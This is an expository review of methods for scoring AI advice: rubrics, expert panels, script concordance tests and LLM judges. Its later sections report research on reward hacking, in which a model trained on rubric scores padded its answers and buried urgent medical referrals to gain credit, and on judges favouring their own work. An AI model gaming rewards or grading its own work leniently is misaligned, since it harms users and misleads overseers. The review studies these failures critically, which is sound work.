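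A reply that makes a clear case for either the new card or the loan, with all five details, scores 5 out of 10. A reply that describes both plans in full and leaves Ruth to choose scores 10. Even a sketchy reply with three details of each plan scores 6, more than a clear recommendation. Reviewers who checked the criteria one at a time would probably miss this problem. Training a model on these scores would teach it to list options and avoid choosing.

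Sometimes a reply should list the options. The 84-year-old man needs to know what each option would mean for him, and a reply that picked one without asking what he wanted would deserve a lower mark. The same applies when the model doesn't know the person's circumstances. Ruth's two plans, however, cost nearly the same and suit her equally well, so a second plan mostly gives her more to read.

### Three repairs

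One way to repair Ruth's rubric is to give it alternative branches. The grader counts the points for each plan separately and keeps only the higher total. If a and b are the points for the card and the loan, and r is 5 when the reply recommends one course and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(max(a, b) + r) / 10.

The grader has to score the details of each plan separately and use the higher score. If any five of the ten details were enough, a reply with three details about the card and two about the loan would get all the points for detail without describing either plan properly. A rubric written as a program, like those of Dhole and colleagues, could apply this rule.

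Another solution is to write criteria that assess the reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. For Ruth, a reply might earn 4 points for comparing the total cost of her options, 3 for checking that she can afford the monthly payments, and 3 for recommending an option that follows from the comparison.

The last fix is to write a set of acceptable answers instead of a single reference answer. The grader passes a reply if it recommends the same course of action as any answer in the set.

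The table applies each method to four invented replies, all of which compare costs and check the monthly payments. The last reply suggests that Ruth borrow the money interest-free from her parents, an option the rubric's writer did not think of.

| Reply | Original rubric | Branches | Reasoning | Set of two answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends the new card | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
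| Recommends the loan | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Describes both, recommends neither | 100% | 50% | 70% | 0% |
| Recommends borrowing from her parents | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

All three repairs give full marks to the two plans the author knew about, but only the reasoning criteria also give full marks to the plan the author missed, which might be the best of the three. Branches and answer sets work well when the good options are few and well known, for example when a clinical guideline lists them.

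Reasoning criteria are harder to apply, though. A grader can check whether a reply states the fee by looking for a number, but has to work through the whole comparison to judge whether the recommendation follows from it. A fluent argument for a bad plan could therefore score well. For someone like Owen, the rubric would also need a hard constraint that no argument could outweigh, such as leaving him enough cash for the rent. For most personal advice, the best rubric probably combines a few hard constraints with criteria about reasoning.

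### What an official answer contributes

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tested how much of a rubric's value comes from its detailed criteria and how much from an official answer. For 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national entrance exams, six LLM judges marked the same answers three times, with less guidance each time.

The ICC was 0.880 when the judges had both the criteria and the official answer. Removing the criteria made little difference, as the ICC was 0.888 and average scores rose by 0.016 of full marks. When the judges lost the official answer as well, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074.

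Only five of the 12 questions had answers that clearly differed in quality. Removing the judges' guidance did more damage on some questions than on others. On a mathematics question and a civics question, judges still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before, presumably because they could work out the answer themselves. On the questions that judges could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its former size.

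Personal advice has no official answer, so most rubrics for it give judges only criteria. The experiment never removed the official answer while keeping the criteria, so it doesn't show that judges of advice will be unreliable however carefully the criteria are written. Three of the 12 questions, all essays, had criteria and no official answer, but the six models' essays got nearly the same scores at every level of guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. No human marked them, so we can't tell which from this study.

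Exams are also an imperfect guide because examiners choose most questions so that one answer is right for every candidate. An official answer then makes marking both more consistent and more accurate. In advice, an official answer can make marking more consistent without making it more accurate. If the judges had the new card as the official answer to Ruth's question, they would probably all mark down the loan, so their ICC could be excellent even though they failed half of the good replies.

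### Credit in proportion to the votes

Medical schools use script concordance tests for questions on which experts disagree. The student reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns a new fact and rates how it affects that diagnosis or treatment, from −2 (for example, much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The name comes from the theory that doctors store their knowledge of an illness as a "script". *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) sets out how to write and score one.

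Experienced doctors take the test first, and their votes become the answer key. The credit for an answer is

credit = votes for that answer / votes for the most popular answer.

Suppose a 45-year-old man has chest pain and shortness of breath, and the possible diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung. The new fact is that his right leg is swollen. Of the ten doctors on the panel, five answer that this makes a clot "much more likely", three answer "more likely" and two answer "no effect".

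| Answer | Votes | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much more likely (+2) | 5 | 5/5 = 1 |
| More likely (+1) | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| No effect (0) | 2 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Less likely (−1) or much less likely (−2) | 0 | 0 |

A student's final score is the average credit across all questions, as a percentage. Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 panel members for important exams and warn that panels of fewer than ten make the scores less reliable. They also say that questions on which the panel partly disagrees separate experienced from inexperienced candidates better than questions on which everyone agrees, although very wide disagreement is only noise.

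Under this rule, the panel's own members would average only (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.76 on this question. A candidate who always guessed the most popular answer would score 1 on every question and beat any doctor on the panel who had ever chosen a less popular one.

Fournier and colleagues give three reasons why even experts may be unable to name a single solution: some of the data are missing, several options are justifiable, or the medical literature has reached no consensus. The scoring rule treats all three alike. If ten advisers split 5, 3 and 2 between the new card, the loan and Ruth's parents, the loan would score 0.6 although it is as good for Ruth as the card. If the two advisers who chose her parents had made a mistake, their answer would still score 0.4.

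### Popularity and correctness

The best-known criticism of the test is that people can exploit its scoring. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed one set of results and calculated that someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the real candidates. They also argued that the partial credits make the answer key logically inconsistent, and concluded that they could not recommend the scoring method.

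In reply, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* that those results came from a panel of only eight. They repeated the calculation for three tests with panels of 16 to 42.

| Test | Average candidate | Answering 0 throughout | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation oncology | 59.3% | 52.2% | 0.7 |
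| Neurology | 67.9% | 53.2% | 1.7 |
| General surgery | 68.1% | 51.7% | 2.2 |

With larger panels, the trick no longer beats the average candidate. However, a common pass mark is two standard deviations below the average, so a candidate using the trick would still pass two of the three tests. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real candidates had used it, but accepted that it seriously threatens the test's validity. They suggest limiting questions with 0 as the most popular answer to less than 10% of the test. In the radiation oncology test, the trick scored below the pass mark when these questions made up less than 7%. But with so few of them, the test rarely checks whether a candidate can recognise irrelevant information. A test of language models would need this safeguard even more if developers also used the scores as a training reward, because models tend to learn such shortcuts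 in training.

A deeper objection is that the most popular answer may be wrong or unstable. *Experts' responses in script concordance tests* (Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues, 2019) had ten Argentine specialists in digestive diseases answer the same 15 cases twice, nine months apart. They agreed only weakly with their own earlier answers (weighted kappa 0.33). In 36% of instances they said they would first have collected more information, and in 20% they said they would not normally have considered the proposed action. They changed their answers 20% of the time when they saw other panel members' reasons.

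Some of the spread in a panel's votes comes from missing facts and from doctors changing their minds, and the scoring rule turns that noise into partial credit. Some of it looks legitimate, because the specialists often considered what was available where they worked. A doctor whose hospital has no scanner may be right to answer differently from one whose hospital does.

Defenders of script concordance testing reply that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4%, compared with 64.9% for 105 students. By contrast, experienced doctors scored worst on the checklists in the study by Hodges and colleagues. But experienced doctors could also agree with an experienced panel because they share its outdated habits.

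Defenders can also point to evidence that partial credit seldom rewards poor reasoning. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, had 209 medical students write down their reasons before choosing each answer. Of the 700 answers that earned partial credit, 696 rested on sound reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had already changed or dropped the questions that divided the panel most, where partial credit is hardest to defend, and one of them judged all the reasoning against the experts' consensus.

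The written reasons were more useful for finding a faulty question. In one question, a man had had stomach pain for three days, and antacids relieved it. The panel's most popular answer was that this made an endoscopy, an internal examination with a camera, much less appropriate. Some students answered "more appropriate" and got no credit. Their reasons showed that they had assumed the pain kept coming back, which would have made their answer sensible. Wan and colleagues then added to the question that the man had never had similar pain before. They could not have identified this omission from the marks alone.

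Another defence is to claim less for the scores. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used the test in a training course, says its scores reflect agreement with "aggregated expert opinion" and not with an outside standard. The scores in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), which gave 750 of these questions to four models from 2024, can be read the same way. GPT-4o came first with 63.6%, and o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 58.5%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior trainees and specialists. Those models are long out of date, but even for a current model, a low score would show only that it often disagrees with doctors. Someone would have to look at the individual answers to find out who was right.

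### Keeping every vote or settling on one answer

The test-maker can use a panel's votes as they are, or have someone settle each dispute and record a single answer, a process called adjudication.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in the influential paper *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against assuming that every item has one true label. They traced disagreement to unclear content, vague instructions and differences between labellers. Borgohain and Mariathas match these causes to parts of the variation in HealthBench: unclear content to the large residual, vague instructions to the criterion, and differences between labellers to the physician. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that developers should keep such variation when they build, train and test models, because several labels can be plausible. Basile and colleagues argue that evaluation should model disagreement instead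 of forcing a consensus.

The practical argument for keeping individual votes is that a majority vote hides how many experts agreed. If six of ten experts pass one reply and all ten pass another, a majority vote records both as passes. Scoring each reply by the share of experts who passed it gives 0.6 and 1.

The experts' votes can also be used to test how well an LLM judge predicts disagreement. Suppose the judge predicts the share of experts who will pass a reply, and its penalty is the squared error of that prediction. If six of ten experts passed the reply, a prediction of 60% gets no penalty, and a prediction of 100% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If the majority vote were used as the correct answer instead, the 100% prediction would get no penalty.

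This works only with enough experts. HealthBench usually has two votes per case, which give little information about how divided the profession is on any one case. Even with ten votes, a 60% share has a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

The case for adjudication is strongest when there is a fact to get right. Suppose two of ten graders overlook a patient's penicillin allergy and pass a reply that recommends amoxicillin. Keeping the spread of grades would give this dangerous reply a score of 0.2, when it should get 0. The same applies to arithmetic, tax rules and drug interactions. A hospital or a regulator may also need one standard that it can publish and defend, even if some of its experts would have chosen another.

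Adjudication, which brings experts together until they agree, takes so much time that few makers of script concordance tests do it. Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. The Argentine specialists who changed their answers may have recognised a better argument or simply deferred to colleagues.

It also requires a way to tell a mistake from a reasonable minority view. In *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration* (Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne, 2026), 16 physiotherapists each answered 21 questions and gave a written reason for every answer. A statistical model used to find faulty answers flagged 11 of the 336 as out of line with the rest. The researchers also read the reasons and found 37 that did not clearly fit the answer, although 20 of those were merely incomplete. The model flagged none of the six clearest cases, in which the reason contradicted the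 answer or the physiotherapist admitted being unable to justify it.

The model flagged 11 answers, including four from one physiotherapist that the first reading had missed. The physiotherapist's reasons were consistent with these answers, but two researchers independently checked the answers against physiotherapy theory and practice and judged them wrong. Another four flagged answers also had consistent reasons, and deleting them would probably have removed legitimate minority views. The panel was small and unusually uniform, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

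Whether to keep the spread of expert votes or settle on one answer therefore depends on why the experts disagree. If a grader made a mistake, the disagreement should be adjudicated. If the question left out a fact the experts needed, it should be rewritten and the answers marked again. When two answers are equally good for the user, both should get full marks, however many experts prefer each. Proportional credit makes most sense when the evidence is unsettled, because the votes then show how divided informed opinion is. When the disagreement is about values, a medical panel's votes show what doctors would want, which may differ from what the 84-year-old man wants.

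A test-maker often won't know why raters disagree when their votes come in. It is therefore safest to store every vote with a short written reason, even if the published score uses one adjudicated answer, because nobody can recover the individual votes from a majority later.

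## Language models as graders

Collecting several expert votes on every answer soon becomes too expensive. Testing 20 models three times each on PRBench took more than a million verdicts. PRBench used an LLM judge, as most large tests now do.

### What the judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model with written marking instructions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses typical instructions. The judge receives one criterion and a conversation that ends with the answer it has to mark. It returns "true" if the answer meets the criterion and "false" if not. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer satisfies all of them. The judge doesn't receive the criterion's weight, because a separate program collects the verdicts and calculates the score.

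For Owen's rubric, the program would send the "card first" reply to the judge four times, once with each criterion. If the judge returned true, false, true and true, the program would calculate the same score as before, 0.30. The judge never assesses whether the reply is good advice, and it has no information about Owen unless the test-maker adds a description of him to the message.

Some judges return evidence and suggestions along with their verdicts. *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) graded replies to people who care for relatives with dementia and other conditions. The judge, GPT-5-nano, answered 29 yes-or-no questions about risks such as ignoring distress or sounding too certain. A reply's score is the share of the 29 risks flagged, so lower is better. For each flagged risk, the judge quoted the passage responsible, which lets a person check the verdict quickly. It also suggested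 three improvements to each reply.

A judge can instead give each answer one overall score, or choose the better of two answers. The table compares the three set-ups for one question with 16 criteria and answers from 20 models.

| Set-up | What the judge returns | Calls to the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | One number per answer, such as 4 out of 5 | 20 |
| Verdict per criterion | "Met" or "not met" for every criterion | 320, or 20 if each call includes the whole list |
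| Choice between two answers | The better answer in each pair, or a tie | 380, with every pair in both orders |

An overall score lets the judge weigh everything together, so a judge given Owen's details could fail the "card first" reply outright, however clear its arithmetic. But nobody can see how the judge arrived at the score. Separate verdicts on each rubric item are much easier to check, but they miss anything the rubric leaves out. A choice between two answers can pick up differences too small to change a score, but it only ranks them, so one reply wins even if both tell Owen to spend his last £1,500.

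### How closely judges match experts

To choose a judge for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three candidate models mark answers that two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave to 101 of the tasks.

| Grader | Average kappa with the experts |
| --- | --- |
| The other expert | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. The models' tiny lead over the experts means little. The experts were slightly ahead on macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal importance, scoring 0.813 against 0.802 for GPT-4.1.

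A judge can reach this level of agreement and still make many errors that neither expert would make. Suppose two experts mark 100 criteria and agree on 80. On the other 20, any verdict from the judge matches exactly one expert, so its average agreement with them is 50%. If the judge disagrees with both experts on 10 of the 80 criteria they agree on, its average agreement across all the criteria is 70 + 10 = 80 out of 100, the same as between the experts. Those ten errors could all be on criteria about dangerous advice.

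Experts can also share a mistake, as the two advisers did when both assumed a client with a steady income. A judge that makes the same mistake will have a high kappa with them.

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 medical tests, compared clinicians' ratings with those of a jury of three language models. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury is a valid substitute for clinicians, but the evidence is thin because it comes from 56 answers and the 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. BERTScore, an automatic comparison with a reference answer, reached 0.44, which is also higher than the figure among clinicians.

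The combined figure covers two kinds of task. The jury did better than the clinicians on 25 answers to medical questions, which are closer to personal advice (0.63 against 0.52), but worse on 31 notes of medical appointments (0.31 against 0.46). Before calculating these figures, Bedi and colleagues adjusted every rater's scores to the same average and spread, so a jury that rated every answer a point too high would have had the same ICC.

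### Agreement with an average of experts

Some studies compare the judge with the combined verdict of a panel, which makes the judge look better. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models checked whether medical summaries contained particular facts. Its kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician.

A panel's verdict is easier to match because the members' individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose the true quality of the answers has a variance of 1, and each expert's marks add an independent error that also has a variance of 1. The correlation between two experts is then 1/2, or 0.50. A judge whose errors have twice that variance correlates less well with a single expert:

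1 / √((1 + 2) × (1 + 1)) = 0.41.

Averaging five experts cuts their error variance to 0.2, so the same judge's correlation with the average is

1 / √((1 + 2) × (1 + 0.2)) = 0.53.

This judge is worse than any of the experts, yet its score of 0.53 against the experts' average is higher than the 0.50 between two individual experts. A fair comparison would test another expert against the same average, which would give 0.65. PRBench avoids this problem by comparing the judge with each expert separately.

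### Cases on which people split

The ideal test of an advice judge would include many cases like the 22.5% in HealthBench on which physicians disagreed. PRBench's check can't distinguish between judges on such cases, because with only two experts, every judge gets the same average agreement on disputed criteria. A useful test needs enough experts per case to show how divided they are, and no such test seems to exist.

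The closest evidence comes from simpler tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on several scales, using instructions of varying detail. People agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment (chance-corrected agreement of 0.68 compared with 0.86). The models were also less accurate on toxicity, where their ratings differed from the average human rating by more than half a point on a seven-point scale in 83% of the set-ups, compared with 3% for sentiment.

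Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that six models agreed with each other much less on open-ended, subjective tasks than on more objective ones. This difference was not visible in the agreement figure for all tasks combined. A judge's overall agreement with people probably overstates how well it handles borderline advice.

### Biases that a detailed rubric reduces

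The order in which a judge sees two answers can decide which one it picks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges, each of which compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

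The direction and size of position bias depend on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict in 908 cases when the two summaries were swapped, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for either position. To correct for this bias, Pombal and colleagues run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes.

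Marking each answer separately against a rubric removes the effect of answer order, but milder order effects remain. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges on four datasets and found that their verdicts changed with the order in which the instructions listed the possible scores, and with the order of the criteria when a judge received several at once. Asking about one criterion at a time avoids the effect of criterion order.

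Yes-or-no criteria also avoid the choice of a numerical scale, which affects scores. Li and colleagues had 12 people and six models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models agreed best with the people on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, by contrast, found slightly smaller errors on fine scales such as 0–100 than on a 1–7 scale. Perhaps no scale is best for every task, so scores from tests with different scales are hard to compare.

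Close agreement between models doesn't show that a scale works. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine models to rate online comments with a questionnaire about hate speech. On a question about violence, the models had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76, but the question's five responses did not form a scale on which each higher response required a more hateful comment.

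Detailed instructions can also make a judge less lenient. In another part of their study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave judges 600 answers to hard exam questions, along with the correct answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, though this figure may be too high because most of the "true" verdicts came from near-unanimous votes among the judges themselves. The researchers defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors that came from passing a wrong answer. Detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but switching to a different model changed it by up to 56.1 points.

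Suppose two judges each make 20 errors on 600 answers, so both are 96.7% accurate. If one wrongly passes 15 answers and the other 4, their leniency (the share of errors that are wrong passes) is 75% and 20%. The stricter judge is usually the safer choice for advice that could harm someone.

Even with a detailed rubric, a weak judge can be far too lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared several models' verdicts on medical criteria with the majority verdict of three leading models. In 37.1% of its verdicts, Qwen3-30B-A3B passed a criterion that the majority had failed, and it made the opposite error in 1.0%. For GPT-5, the figures were 4.4% and 3.0%.

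The same study sorted 53,447 wrongly passed criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in the other 29% it accepted something related but different. If a criterion for Owen is "Recommends a reserve that would cover the user's rent while he cannot work", a judge making the last kind of mistake might accept "some people like to keep a little cash aside".

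Strictness also changes between generations of models. Across 33 models, Sachdeva and Boudol found that more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (correlation 0.52). Test-makers who replace a judge should therefore re-score old answers with the new one, because otherwise the change of judge may look like a change in the quality of advice.

### Biases that persist

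Long answers keep their advantage under a rubric because they tend to meet more criteria (see the section on rubrics). In the simulated consultations of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling the length of a model's replies was associated with a gain of 1.7 to 3.0 places out of eight, depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tried to separate length from content by padding answers with filler. Three of the five judges preferred the padded versions, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all five usually chose the longer one. People can also reward length. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores for one set of essays had a correlation of 0.71 with length, while the model's scores depended less on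 length. The model's main bias was in how strictly it marked.

Judges also favour answers that they wrote themselves, and here a rubric helps very little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. The researchers measured bias on each answer as

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

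If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +3. The score compares ranks of the same answer, so writing well does not by itself make a model look biased.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. When the researchers removed the rubric for 100 of the questions, the average bias was 1.26, so the rubric had made almost no difference. Telling the judges who wrote each answer lowered the bias by only 0.09, which suggests that they respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning and not to the name. The bias was smaller in the simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

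Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which ranking was right in any one case. But it is unlikely that all eight models were right to rate their own work more highly than the other models did.

Pombal and colleagues measured how much models favour themselves when grading HealthBench, using the majority vote of five models as the standard. GPT-5 overscored itself by about 4.6 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, and Gemma 3 4B did so by almost 11. The two Llama models showed no such preference. Differences this large could easily change the order of leading models. The bias was greater on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and on penalties. The −8 in Owen's rubric for leaving him without cash is a penalty of this kind.

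In a separate test with instructions that a program could check, the bias was much worse when judges chose between two answers than when they used a rubric. But judges that gave an overall score were about as biased as those that used a rubric. Accurate judges could also be biased. On programming problems, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed work as that of unrelated models.

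Combining judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. A simpler precaution is to use a judge that isn't one of the models being tested, as Goel and colleagues did, although the judge may still favour related models.

### Correcting a judge with human marks

Test-makers can measure a judge's average error by having people mark some of the same answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly checked it against people.

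Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers an average score of 0.84. Experts then mark 100 of them and give an average of 0.80, where the judge gave those same answers 0.85. The judge was 0.05 too generous on the checked answers, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is

0.84 + (0.80 − 0.85) = 0.79.

This assumes the 100 answers are a random sample of the 1,000. If the experts checked only the answers that looked suspicious, the judge's error on them could be much larger than its error on the rest.

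Even with a random sample, 0.79 is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on how much the gap between judge and experts varies from answer to answer. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20 / √100 = 0.02, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.83. Two models with corrected averages of 0.79 and 0.81 would be too close to rank.

The judge is useful only if its scores track the experts' scores well. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Their 100 marks alone would give a standard error of 0.025, so the judge's 1,000 scores have improved the estimate only slightly. If the gap between the judge's and the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error would fall to 0.01. Experts working without a judge would have to mark about 625 answers to match that.

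The correction applies to the average and can be badly wrong for a particular group. Suppose 10 of the 100 checked answers went to people in Owen's position, and the judge scored those 10 answers 0.50 too high and the other 90 correctly. The average error is again 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from every score would leave the answers to people like Owen 0.45 too high and make the others 0.05 too low. Testers therefore need a separate sample of checked answers for each group they care about. They also need one for each model they compare, since the judge may give higher scores to its own answers.

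More elaborate corrections adjust individual scores. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) turned each rubric into a fixed checklist, made the judge cite evidence from the text, and used 200 human-scored examples to convert its verdicts to the human scale. On new essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) was 0.71, compared with 0.44 when it read the rubric and gave a score directly. The method was less successful on summaries, where other methods did better with two of the four judges. Hong and colleagues did not test it on advice. No method of this kind can correct errors that the human graders share.

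### Training on the scores

When a judge only marks finished answers, a flaw in the judge or the rubric affects only the scores. If a model is trained on those scores, the flaw also affects its later answers, because the model learns to produce more answers like the ones that scored well only because of the flaw.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how often a training judge gave credit that stronger judges rejected. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical rubrics and, at regular intervals, had three stronger judges check the criteria for which it had newly gained credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

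The better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out (see the section on rubrics). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. Judges with the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three judge models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions, and rated the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate and less relevant.

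The clearest health example comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained Qwen3-4B with medical rubrics and the usual weighted sum. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physician-written criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by making an emergency referral clear.

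After training, the model's answers were four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers traced this behaviour to the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more specific item, even without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. A model could therefore raise its reward by replacing the key advice with a mention of something extra.

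Making the trained model's answers 42% shorter did not restore their quality. Grouping the same criteria and awarding a group's points only when an answer met every criterion in it recovered a third of the loss. The full method also cancels a group's points for a serious failure such as delaying urgent care. With this method, the model scored 35.0 on the ordinary criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, where the untrained model still did far better at 54.1.

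A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the grading in this study, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. But two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Both judges found that the same kind of training improved creative writing, so it isn't always harmful. A developer who trains a model on rubric scores needs to test it with criteria that weren't used in training, and preferably with human graders.

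## Preferences and personal fit

Which people should do that grading depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A pharmacist can check anyone's dose, but Owen probably knows better than any adviser how badly he would sleep with no savings. Researchers who score how well advice fits a person have taken their standard from the user, experts, the user's past writing or choices, or invented personas.

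### Rubrics written by users

In *LifeVal*, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) had people write rubrics for their own tasks. OpenAI released the test in November 2026, with 169 tasks in areas such as managing money, moving home, job hunting and childcare. To decide which areas mattered most, the researchers asked Americans what they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with various everyday activities. Of the 3,837 people who completed the survey, the researchers used answers only from the 1,826 who passed every check of attention and understanding.

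Each task writer had done the task several times in their own life and lived with the results for more than a year. Writers supplied a request, any files a model would need, other relevant facts, and their real ChatGPT history with identifying details replaced. They also wrote the rubric, because Yang and colleagues believe only someone with this experience knows the correct outcome "in the long run for them".

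Each task went through at least three rounds of human review. Another task writer checked that it was accurate, realistic and complete. A trained reviewer checked that it was hard enough and that a model could complete it with the information provided, and a third reviewer approved it. Meanwhile, one language model attempted the task and another traced the first model's failures to the rubric, the prompt or context, the software or the model itself. Human reviewers decided whether to accept the suggested corrections.

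The tested models work in simulated apps and websites. GPT-5.6 marks each criterion using the reply, any files the model created and a record of what changed in the apps, so a model gets no credit for reporting an appointment it didn't book. A second automated grader gives zero to any attempt that exploits the simulation's internal software.

### Whether context makes a task objective

Yang and colleagues claim that subjective tasks can be graded objectively with enough context. For example, they say "What should I have for dinner?" has an objective answer for a model that knows the user's preferences and recent meals.

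The same model scored substantially lower when its context left out the facts that writers had supplied directly. Removing past conversations and memories, the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user, had a much smaller effect. Moving the supplied facts into the past conversations lowered scores about as much as deleting them.

The researchers also calculated how often the model met criteria that depended on a single source of personal information.

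| Where the information was | Criteria met |
| --- | --- |
| Past conversations | 33.3% |
| Memories | 47.8% |
| Facts supplied directly | 55.8% |
| The same facts, moved into past conversations | 41.5% |

Even the 33.3% may overstate how well the model used past conversations. Yang and colleagues inspected the criteria in this group that the model had met every time. In each case, the information the model needed was also available elsewhere in the task, or the model could have guessed it from the conversations' titles.

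These results show that good answers depend on who is asking, and that models struggle to find the relevant facts in a long history. They don't show that context determines a single best answer. Someone who likes fish and pasta and had pizza last night might be happy with any of a dozen dinners. Owen's bank records would show what an empty account could cost him, but not how much he would give up to be free of debt, so two men with identical records could reasonably choose differently.

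To test directly whether the context determines the answer, researchers could give several strangers the full context without the rubric, ask each to write their own, and check whether those rubrics rank replies much as the owner's does. LifeVal doesn't include such a test. Its reviewers judged tasks that already had a rubric and accepted only those that a model could complete with the information provided, so they partly selected for tasks where the context was sufficient. Even the owner might not write the same rubric twice. The AttuneBench participant who reread his own conversation weeks later matched only 60% of his original preferences.

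The claim is easier to defend if "objectively" means only that different graders give similar marks when they use the owner's rubric. To check this, 17 people graded GPT-5.5's work on 30 of the tasks. Their average mark was 83.61%, and GPT-5.6's average mark for the same work was 84.20%. The human and model marks had a correlation of 0.864.

The matching averages are weak evidence on their own. If people gave two replies 95% and 65%, and the model gave them 65% and 95%, both averages would be 80%. The correlation rules out anything that bad, but it leaves room for sizeable errors on single tasks. If the human marks had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error in predicting them from the model's marks would be

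15 × √(1 − 0.864²) = 7.6 points.

With only 30 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation also runs from about 0.73 to 0.93.

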